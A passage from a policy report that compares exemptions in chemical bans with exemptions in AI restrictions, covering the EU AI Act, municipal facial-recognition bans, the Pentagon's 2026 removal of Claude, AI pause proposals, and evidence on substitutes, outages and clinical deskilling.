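A ban without exemptions can also fail after governments have agreed to it. Several states opted out of the whole UV-328 ban because they were waiting for aircraft containing the chemical. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Mexico was not supposed to allow mercury in chlorine production after 2025 but needed a strategy for complying, which the Minamata Convention's compliance committee recommended it carry out by 2028. The Montreal Protocol allows exemptions, and its parties have still eliminated 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting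 substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

This defence does not justify every exemption, though. Nobody has shown that agreement on chlorpyrifos required 22 exemptions instead of seven. India could also have stayed outside the ban by not ratifying it, so an exemption was not its only protection.

More exemptions have not brought more bans, either. An IPEN analysis cited in Down To Earth found that the Stockholm parties listed 18 chemicals or groups for elimination between 2001 and 2011 but only eight between 2012 and 2022, while granting more exemptions in the second period. The later chemicals were probably harder to ban, with or without exemptions. Most of the first twelve were already out of use, whereas short-chain chlorinated paraffins, banned in 2017, were so widely used that the experts took ten years to recommend a ban.

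### Whether exemptions discourage substitutes

People who are allowed to keep using a product have less reason to look for a replacement. Leaded aviation fuel supports this objection to exemptions, since a version with less lead has been approved but no American refiner sells it.

Drug companies developed CFC-free inhalers while CFC inhalers were still exempt, because they expected the exemption to end and a company without a CFC-free product would then have had nothing to sell. The objection that exemptions discourage the development of substitutes is therefore much stronger against exemptions that users expect to last than against those with a credible end.

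Exemptions also affect what companies tell regulators. After the chlorpyrifos decision, Down To Earth quoted an observer who asked why industry would go to the expert committee when "they can just come here and avoid scientific scrutiny". Delegates had similar worries about UV-328. If a company can obtain an exemption after a ban, it has less reason to investigate its supply chain beforehand. A competitor that has already paid to switch may also be undercut, as GlaxoSmithKline argued about CFC inhalers.

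To limit the damage, the parties urged one another not to reopen a ban in this way again. They also asked every country that uses the UV-328 exemption to report each year on its quantities and progress towards stopping. Countries that use DDT report less often, and the treaty has never required such reports for pre-existing stocks of halon in aircraft.

### Bans without exemptions

Seven cases are too few to separate four explanations, particularly when several causes acted together. CFC inhalers had a cap, good substitutes and manufacturers who wanted the exemption closed, so no one can say how fast they would have disappeared with only two of the three. The seven cases also include only products that stayed in use under an exemption. They leave out bans where nobody needed an exemption and bans where governments refused users' requests for one.

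The United States banned leaded petrol for cars after 1995 with no exemption for owners of older cars, but manufacturers had been building cars for unleaded petrol since the mid-1970s, so few drivers still needed it. The Stockholm parties also banned chlordecone, an old insecticide, with no exemptions, on their experts' advice, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Listing of chlordecone*. Hardly anyone was still making it by then. In both cases, users had switched before the ban took full effect. This supports the view that substitutes matter most, and does so more clearly than the seven exempted uses do.

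PFHxS, a fluorochemical related to PFOS and PFOA, would be a better test. The parties gave PFOA eight exemptions when they banned it in 2019 but gave PFHxS none when they banned it in 2022. Researchers could compare how quickly users of each chemical found substitutes and how much the switch cost them.

South Africa's return to DDT in 2000, after mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids had appeared, is a reason for caution about bans without exemptions.

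## AI restrictions that already contain exemptions

Governments have banned some uses of AI, and in one case a single company's AI, while letting certain users continue. The oldest ban below dates from 2019, so it is too early to tell whether exempted uses of AI shrink over decades. But the drafters had to settle the same questions as the parties to the chemical treaties: who grants exemptions, by what test, for how much use, until when, and who has to prove the case.

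### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices, sets conditions for "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants, and leaves most other AI alone. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It added two bans, for a total of ten, and rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

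The bans on emotion recognition and on live identification by police both have exceptions. A separate provision, called a derogation, allows some high-risk systems to be used before their makers finish the required checks. The table follows the amended text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| | Emotion recognition at work and in schools | Live identification by police | High-risk systems not yet assessed |
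|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The supplier or user | A judge or independent authority, for each use | A national regulator, for each system |
| Test | Medical or safety reasons | Strictly necessary for a listed purpose | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life |
| Cap | None | None on the number of uses | None on the number of systems |
| End date | None | Each use is limited in time | When the assessment is finished |
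| Burden of proof | On the user, if a regulator asks | On the police | On the applicant |

Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. A company doesn't have to apply for this exception. It decides for itself that its reason qualifies, much as a dentist decides that a patient needs amalgam. But an employer could install a system for its whole workforce, not just one person at a time, and has an interest in interpreting "safety" broadly.

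In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission tried to narrow how the medical and safety exceptions to the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools are read. It said that safety covers people's lives and health but not the protection of property against theft, and that general monitoring of stress at work is not a medical use. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Act's definition of emotion leaves out physical states such as pain and tiredness, so a device that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep is outside the ban and needs no exception.

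The rules for the police are much stricter. Officers may use live facial recognition in public places for only three purposes:

- to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- to locate suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder and armed robbery.

Each member state must first pass its own law allowing this, and it can allow less than the Act does. A judge or independent authority must then approve each use, weighing the harm that might occur without the system against the effect on people's rights. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. National authorities report the uses every year. This procedure resembles the Montreal Protocol's, although there is no limit on how many uses can be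 approved.

The ban applies only to live identification. Police who compare faces with recordings afterwards are using a high-risk system, which the Act permits under conditions. This distinction mattered in 2025, when Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify participants. Civil liberties groups said this broke the AI Act, since attending a march is not on the list of serious crimes. Their argument depends partly on how quickly the police process the images. Users may find it easier to qualify under a different rule than to meet a strict test, as American nurseries did with methyl bromide.

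There is little record of how the exceptions work in practice. The first bans have applied since February 2025, but AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a weak source, reports no formal enforcement action over them. Without investigations, regulators can't know how many employers are relying on a safety reason, or how good those reasons are.

The derogation for high-risk systems, by contrast, lets a national regulator allow a particular system into use before its maker has completed the assessment normally required for sale. The regulator can do this only for exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment or key infrastructure. The assessment shows that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The regulator must still conclude that the system meets those requirements, and other member states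 have 15 days to object.

Regulators have had little occasion to use the derogation because the duties it relaxes have not yet begun. The Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this delay first among the changes companies need to know about. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the amendment "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply".

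The Commission had argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready, which is a fair reason for some delay. But the delay covers every maker of a high-risk system, even if nobody urgently needs the system, and no maker had to prove anything to qualify. It therefore frees far more AI from the rules than the derogation is likely to.

The Act also contains two large carve-outs. It does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. And most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin can stay there without meeting them, unless their makers change the design significantly. (Public authorities eventually have to bring theirs into line.)

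### Facial recognition in San Francisco and New Orleans

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition, as Mehrotra (2019) reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*. Private companies could still use it, and MIT Technology Review's *Why San Francisco’s ban on face recognition is only the start* predicted that this exemption would be harder to close.

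San Francisco's ban on facial recognition made no allowance for city-owned phones that unlock when they recognise the owner's face, which many employees carried. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) supposed that staff had broken the law repeatedly before the city amended it that December. Departments may now buy such a device if it is "critically necessary" and has no alternative. According to Smart Cities Dive, they must look for alternatives first, and the exemption applies only if the feature cannot be deleted. Biometric Update reports that employees still may not use the feature.

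San Francisco's test resembles the Montreal Protocol's, but it exempts the phone while still banning the use of its facial recognition. The city could keep that ban because the phone's owner can unlock it with a code instead. Like the airline industry with UV-328, the city had overlooked something restricted in products it already used. AI is at least as easy to overlook as UV-328, since suppliers build it into products that people buy for other reasons.

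New Orleans prohibited facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, during a rise in murders, the city council amended the ban to let detectives request searches for suspects in violent crimes. A supervisor had to approve each request, and the police had to report the requests to the council. Scanning crowds remained illegal. Politico found in 2023 that the police had run only about 15 searches in the first year and that most had produced no match.

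Police use of facial recognition was wider and less closely supervised than this exemption suggested. In May 2025, the Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been scanning faces on the street for two years and sending officers automatic alerts. The alerts bypassed the approval and reporting rules, so the council's figures missed most of the facial recognition that police relied on. A cap or a reporting duty works only if it covers every way users can obtain the product.

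### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The exemption closest to the 1992 test comes from the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In 2026 it removed the AI company Anthropic's products from its systems over a dispute about contract terms. The Department did not regard AI itself as a hazard, and it replaced Anthropic's model, Claude, with other companies' AI.

The Department of War began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Department's head, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses. When it refused, he declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Department argued that a vendor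 must not "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, as Fortune (2026) reported.

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Davies allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical activities" that directly support national security operations and for which "no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. The memo reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

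The memo put the burden of proof on the applicant, as the Montreal Protocol does, and required it to show need, a lack of alternatives and steps to limit harm. But one official decided, and no panel of outside experts checked a unit's claims. The passages that Reuters and CBS News quoted set no cap or end date.

The exemption was also hard to reconcile with the Department's reasoning. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, had written that Anthropic might cause its software to stop working. If so, the danger was greatest in the mission-critical activities that could qualify for an exemption. Exemptions for CFCs do not raise this problem, because a tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer whether it comes from an asthma inhaler or a hair spray.

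The deadline moved by only about a month. Hegseth's first announcement implied 27 August. Davies's memo made it 2 September, and a nearly identical memo in April restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced these changes and explained that contractors found compliance hard because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application relies on Claude. The Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to find and report every use, and another month to remove them.

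In March, the Department was still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, and its chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October.

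Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which supplies the military's Maven data platform, said the change had no operational impact. In an interview summarised by Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, he said the Department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as models whose weights anyone can download. Michael claimed that soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Both men had reasons to present the switch as a success. One anonymous official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the gap to the military platform's limits on users, such as not letting them build agents, and not to the replacement models.

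Neither Michael nor Sankar mentioned any activity that still needed Claude. If Davies granted exemptions, they were probably few or short-lived. This is the quickest removal of a critical product in this comparison, probably because several rivals already sold close substitutes. The episode shows that a military can change AI suppliers in about seven months, but it is poor evidence of how long a military would need to stop using AI.

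Courts disagreed about whether the removal was lawful. By March, the government had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and told defence contractors to end all business with the company. That month the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) provisionally blocked these measures, partly because the Department had not considered less intrusive ones, which Congress requires it to do. The court's final ruling in August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the government's evidence "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found the designation "illegal and baseless". She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

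Hegseth had also acted under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. can review actions under it. In April that court declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of a military at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the removal by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and cost of examining every possible use. The dissenting judge thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor who openly enforces its own terms.

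Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so. The majority's reasoning is already useful for designing exemptions, though. A government that bans everything first and invites exceptions afterwards can move quickly, because users have to identify their own critical needs. But this approach relies on users knowing what they depend on, and many contractors did not.

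### Proposals to pause or slow AI

The best-known proposals to pause AI would leave existing systems running. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of technology, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute did not ask anyone to stop using GPT-4, and it urged developers to make existing systems safer and more accurate. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it.

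Neither text has a separate exemption for hospitals or power grids, and neither needs one, because both exempt everything already in use, however trivial or dangerous the use. This kind of pause resembles the ban on making new halon, which let owners keep the gas they had. Unlike halon, though, a model is not used up by running it.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with explicit exemptions. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, less than the usual estimates for GPT-4, and monitor smaller runs above 10²². An international body could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, in fields that its director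 considers safe.

This test is about danger, whereas the 1992 test is about need. A self-driving car could qualify even if society could manage without it. A new general-purpose model that a hospital depended on might not, because its broad abilities are what the treaty is meant to prevent. That choice is defensible for a hazard that could spread far beyond its user, but it means that a critical use would not be enough to qualify for an exemption.

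Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, went further in Time magazine in 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, without exceptions for governments or militaries, and for shutting down the large computer clusters. Because companies often use the same clusters to train and run models, his proposal would probably take many existing services offline.

Under the milder proposals, critical users could keep their systems but might be unable to replace them with better ones. The appeals court in Washington touched on this problem when it said that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Most proposed limits on training would allow small updates, but a military or a hospital that needed a much more capable model, for example to defend its networks against new attacks, would have to ask for an exemption. Of these proposals,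 only the draft treaty specifies who could grant one.

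## What could replace AI in critical uses

Under a test like the 1992 one, a government could exempt a critical use of AI only if nothing else could do the work well enough. The uses most likely to qualify are clinical care, cyber defence, military and intelligence work, running infrastructure such as power grids, and maintaining software. In each, users could turn to another developer's model, an older or narrower model, conventional software, or people. How good the substitute has to be depends on what AI now does in that use.

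### How far critical users depend on AI

People can depend on AI to build a system or to run it. Wu (2026) measured the two separately in *AIDA*. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages from 2025 and 2026 and compared it with automated trading on public blockchains, which record both when traders release new programs and when existing programs trade. On the Ethereum blockchain, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by a third on the day of an eight-hour outage. It was about a third below normal again two days later, then rebounded. Programs already in use kept trading as usual. They have to react within milliseconds, and a language model takes several seconds to answer, so traders use AI to write the programs but not to make the trades.

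The core functions of infrastructure probably work in a similar way. Equipment that disconnects a faulty power line has to act within a fraction of a second, and engineers built it long before language models existed. A grid operator who lost AI could probably keep the power on but would take longer to write software or plan repairs. However, an outage of a few hours doesn't show what happens to a system that nobody can update quickly for a year.

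Software maintenance depends on AI more directly. In a field experiment at two companies, developers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed about 26 per cent more tasks, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). Today's coding agents do much more of the work than Copilot did then, so developers would probably lose more without them.

In military and intelligence work, dependence on AI was deep but concentrated. The Pentagon analysed intelligence with Claude through the Maven platform, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, Vincent reports. Some use is compulsory. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Such a rule increases use without showing that anyone needs AI, much as the US military's technical standard for firefighting foam made PFAS look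 indispensable.

Clinical AI often advises a doctor who would do the work anyway. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, finds that doctors in randomised trials generally detect more adenomas with AI, especially very small ones. But nobody has yet shown that this prevents deaths, and doctors using AI also remove 39 per cent more growths of a kind that rarely matters. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial under everyday conditions that found no benefit. A regulator might therefore decide that this use is helpful but not necessary, in which case it would not need to consider substitutes.

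### What each substitute would do about the hazard

A substitute for AI helps a regulator only if it removes the reason for the ban. The table is based on the assumption that the government is worried about powerful general-purpose models as a class, because people could misuse or lose control of them. Its entries are judgements, except for the Pentagon's seven months.

| Substitute | Performance | Cost | Time to switch | Removes the hazard? |
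|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | Usually close | Moving and retesting systems | About seven months at the Pentagon | No |
| Older general-purpose model | Lower, but enough for some tasks | Low while a company still offers it | Short | Partly |
| Narrow model | Good at one task | Development and approval for each task | Short if one exists, otherwise years | Mostly |
| Conventional software | Good where programmers can specify the rules | High to write, low to run | Long, unless already installed | Yes |
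| People | Good where they have kept in practice | Wages and training | Immediate for practised staff, years for new ones | Yes |

### Another developer's model

When the Pentagon banned Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on its unclassified systems, and officials were still discussing classified access, according to Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. Access was therefore at least as big an obstacle as performance. In September 2026, Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He also said users found xAI's Grok much faster than Claude or ChatGPT, and that each model suited different missions.

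The Pentagon objected to only one supplier. A government worried about what general-purpose models can do would gain nothing from switching suppliers. If it were worried about mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, a replacement without Anthropic's restrictions could increase the risk.

A second supplier may not be a reliable backup either. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for many users on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Claude was disrupted for nearly three hours, and some of Grok's services for about three and a half. OpenAI's first fault lasted 34 minutes, and Claude was down throughout.

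Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, OpenAI a routing error, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to other companies that use the centre, without naming them. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* asks whether the services share a dependency that outsiders cannot see. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a hospital or ministry that pays for two models has no easy way to check that they run on separate equipment.

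### Older and narrower models

An older model can do less, so it is generally less dangerous and may still be good enough for routine work. But if the same company runs the old model and the new one, both can fail together. The September outage affected Claude Opus 4.6 as well as much newer models, according to *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026). To keep an old model as a backup, a user would need to run it on separate computers, which is possible only if the developer has released the model or agrees to install it there.

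Narrow models remove more of the hazard. The software that marks growths in a colonoscopy cannot write a computer virus or plan an attack, and a ban on general-purpose models might not cover it. But someone has to develop, test and approve a separate model for each task, just as drug companies had to reformulate CFC inhalers one drug at a time. That is feasible for reading scans, but intelligence analysts ask different questions every day, and no set of narrow models would cover everything they now ask a general one.

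### Conventional software

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer has written, so testers can check in advance how it will behave. It is a good substitute for AI where someone can specify the rules, as in trading or disconnecting power lines, but a poor one for summarising a thousand reports in several languages. Many organisations still have the software they used before AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users of language models gave them up for four days. The participants went back to ordinary search engines, which still worked, but they found it tiring to think up and refine keywords.

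The traders in Wu's study use programs that run without AI, but many of the traders evidently rely on AI to write new ones. A government that banned AI from running critical systems but let it write their software would still face some of the hazard, because a model could introduce faults that human reviewers miss. Banning it from writing software as well would make conventional software slower and more expensive to produce, just when more users needed it.

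### Whether doctors can take the work back

If doctors lose skill while they use AI, removing it could leave patients worse off than if nobody had introduced it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported the first real-world sign of such skill loss, in 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI for colonoscopies. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

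*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) would mean missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand. According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and a co-author said the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior" and found it especially notable because every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

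Other researchers doubted that AI was the cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also questioned whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Allan Tucker of Brunel University noted that the centres made major changes to their endoscopy departments during the study.

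*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists further objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. Both should have fallen if doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas, though the study may have been too small to detect the declines.

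A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when AI is withdrawn. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is simpler than counting those with adenomas because it needs no laboratory analysis.

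| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. The experienced doctors had not benefited from AI, so they had nothing to replace. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but by the last phase they had about 17 more months of practice on average, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

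The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a drop of about five points, from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent. The result makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a slightly smaller one.

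Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any skill doctors lose may return once AI is gone. If so, the Polish result indicates what might happen in a sudden outage, and the Norwegian result indicates what to expect some months after a ban. A hospital could then plan for a few weeks of closer supervision instead of years of retraining.

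Two other studies found no harm. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues discuss, followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI and saw no decline in what they detected without it, though the doctors may simply have improved with time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better when working independently than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, but it examined what happens to people who never learned the job without AI, which the Polish study could not do.

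### Whether other workers can

Laboratory experiments outside medicine are less encouraging. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which participants worked through 12 problems of increasing difficulty. Those with AI solved more problems and gave up less often than the control group. When the researchers removed the AI for a final set of three, the participants who had been using it solved fewer than the control group and skipped more. More people had dropped out of the control group, perhaps leaving the more capable ones, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

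*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, 11 per cent fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had never asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of the gap may reflect who needed help. People's scores while using AI also overestimated how well they would do alone. An employer who judges staff only by their work with AI may therefore be too confident that they could manage without it.

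These experiments are about learning an unfamiliar task, while the colonoscopy studies are mostly about people who had already mastered one. Losing AI should therefore be hardest for organisations whose newer staff never learned to do the work themselves. A junior programmer in Oh and colleagues' study called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another participant said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

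People can also learn from AI. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that the effect depends on how people use AI, and reports that feedback prompting users to reflect on their own thinking led them to delegate fewer answers to it. It is harder to get them to perform better alone than people who never had AI. Before any ban, a hospital or software company that wanted to keep people as a substitute could choose tools that give such feedback, or have staff do some of the work unaided.

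### What people do when AI is unavailable

Critical users already have to manage without AI sometimes. Wu counted 709 disruptions lasting 1 to 24 hours at 17 developers from January 2025 to October 2026, averaging about three and a half hours. Many users wait. The traders released their programs a few days late, and Oh and colleagues' participants postponed tasks or dropped them. "I've been putting things off," one said, adding that she should start now that the study was over.

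When participants in Oh and colleagues' study could not wait, they accepted lower standards, worked overtime or asked other people for help. Asking felt like imposing on others, but two participants found people more helpful than AI. Several said they understood their work better because they had done it themselves. Most of the ten were students, and none had a job in which a mistake or delay could kill someone, whereas a hospital cannot accept a less careful diagnosis when its software is down.

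Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was a longer test, though now an old one. According to *Beyond Code*, researchers found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Less experienced developers even improved. But the researchers looked only at a short period, when developers relied on AI much less than they do now. By contrast, Cornelißen writes that on 3 September 2026 people working with coding agents had nothing to switch to, because the three obvious services were all down.

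Short outages probably understate the harm a ban would do, because people can postpone work for a while but not indefinitely. They also overstate it in one respect, because an outage comes without warning, while a ban with a set date gives users time to train staff, write software and decide which tasks matter. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that if a cyber-attack suddenly took AI away, doctors used to it might do worse than they did before they had it. Hospitals need a plan for that whether or not governments restrict AI, and a regulator could ask exemption applicants to show what happened during their last outage.

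### Why cyber defence is different

Cyber defence becomes harder as attackers get better tools, so defenders can argue that they need AI because others have it. This differs from an asthma patient's need for an inhaler, which does not depend on what anyone else uses.

The argument depends on open-weight models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the model and run it privately. A government can close a company's online service, but it cannot find and delete every copy of a published model. A ban would therefore take AI away from hospitals, utilities and ministries that obeyed the law, while criminals and hostile states kept using it.

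The nearest parallel in the chemical record is malaria control in KwaZulu-Natal, where pyrethroids were an adequate substitute for DDT until resistant mosquitoes arrived. Substitutes for AI in cyber defence can fail in the same way. Firewalls, backups and scanners that recognise known malicious files all work without AI, but an attacker whose model finds new flaws can get past those scanners. Human experts can look for the same flaws, but if attackers automate the search, defenders would need many more experts than they have now. The closest substitute is therefore another AI model, which poses the same hazard because a model that can find flaws to repair can also help attackers exploit them.

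The argument is strong, but it justifies less than it first seems to. If governments also stopped developers from training stronger models, attackers would have only the models already published, and defenders could run the same ones. Defenders would need AI as good as the attackers', not the best that anyone could build. This reasoning fails if a hostile government secretly keeps training new models, and defenders with evidence of that would have good grounds to ask for stronger ones.

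Some of the work can also be finished, because once a developer has repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, no attacker can exploit it, however good their model. That favours a temporary exemption for finding and repairing flaws in existing software, starting with programs that many organisations share. A few specialist teams could do much of this, so companies with networks would not each need their own exemption. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and many owners install repairs late or never, so defenders would probably ask for extensions.

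Attackers could keep the published models indefinitely, but the models can become less useful to them. Defenders could regularly run the strongest published models against their own systems and record the flaws the models find. If the models stopped finding serious flaws that conventional tools and people had missed, defenders would have a much weaker case for keeping AI.

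## What exemptions would leave in place if AI were partly withdrawn

No government has yet banned general-purpose AI models, which can attempt almost any task, while exempting critical users such as hospitals, power companies and armed forces. Any forecast of what such a ban would leave in use is therefore an inference from the chemical exemptions and the few bans on AI so far.

Nobody seems to have applied the whole 1992 test to AI, although some papers come close. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for international control of advanced AI, cites the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent and would not restrict narrow systems such as those for medical imaging. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus about the risk, identifiable alternatives and financial help for developing countries, but warns that AI moves faster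 and involves more diverse actors.

Other papers set tests for when AI is necessary without proposing a ban. *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety* (2026) calls a query unnecessary if a tool without AI could help about as well and use fewer resources. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) recommends that organisations use AI only where it materially improves on a rule, a guideline or a form. These tests are mainly about cost and resources, so a dangerous use could easily pass them.

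### Six predictions

Each prediction in the table assumes that AI resembles the chemicals in some respect, which is sometimes doubtful.

| Prediction | Cases behind it | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Governments exempt critical uses first, however hazardous | DDT sprayed in homes; the Pentagon's memo on Claude | A government refuses a use it accepts as critical because the hazard is too great |
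| Exemptions with no cap or end date last | Quarantine use of methyl bromide; chemical feedstocks | Uncapped uses of AI shrink as fast as capped ones with similar substitutes |
| Supplying exempt users keeps the withdrawal reversible | South Africa's return to DDT | Exempt supply continues, but a government that wants AI back needs many years to restore it |
| A few demanding users hold a shared system in place | Leaded aviation fuel | Developers retire their general models while exempt users still want them |
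| Credible end dates speed up substitutes | CFC inhalers | Users with an end date do no more to find substitutes than users without one |
| Users keep the option after they stop | The DDT register | Most users give up their permission and delete their models soon after stopping |

### Which uses would stay, and for how long

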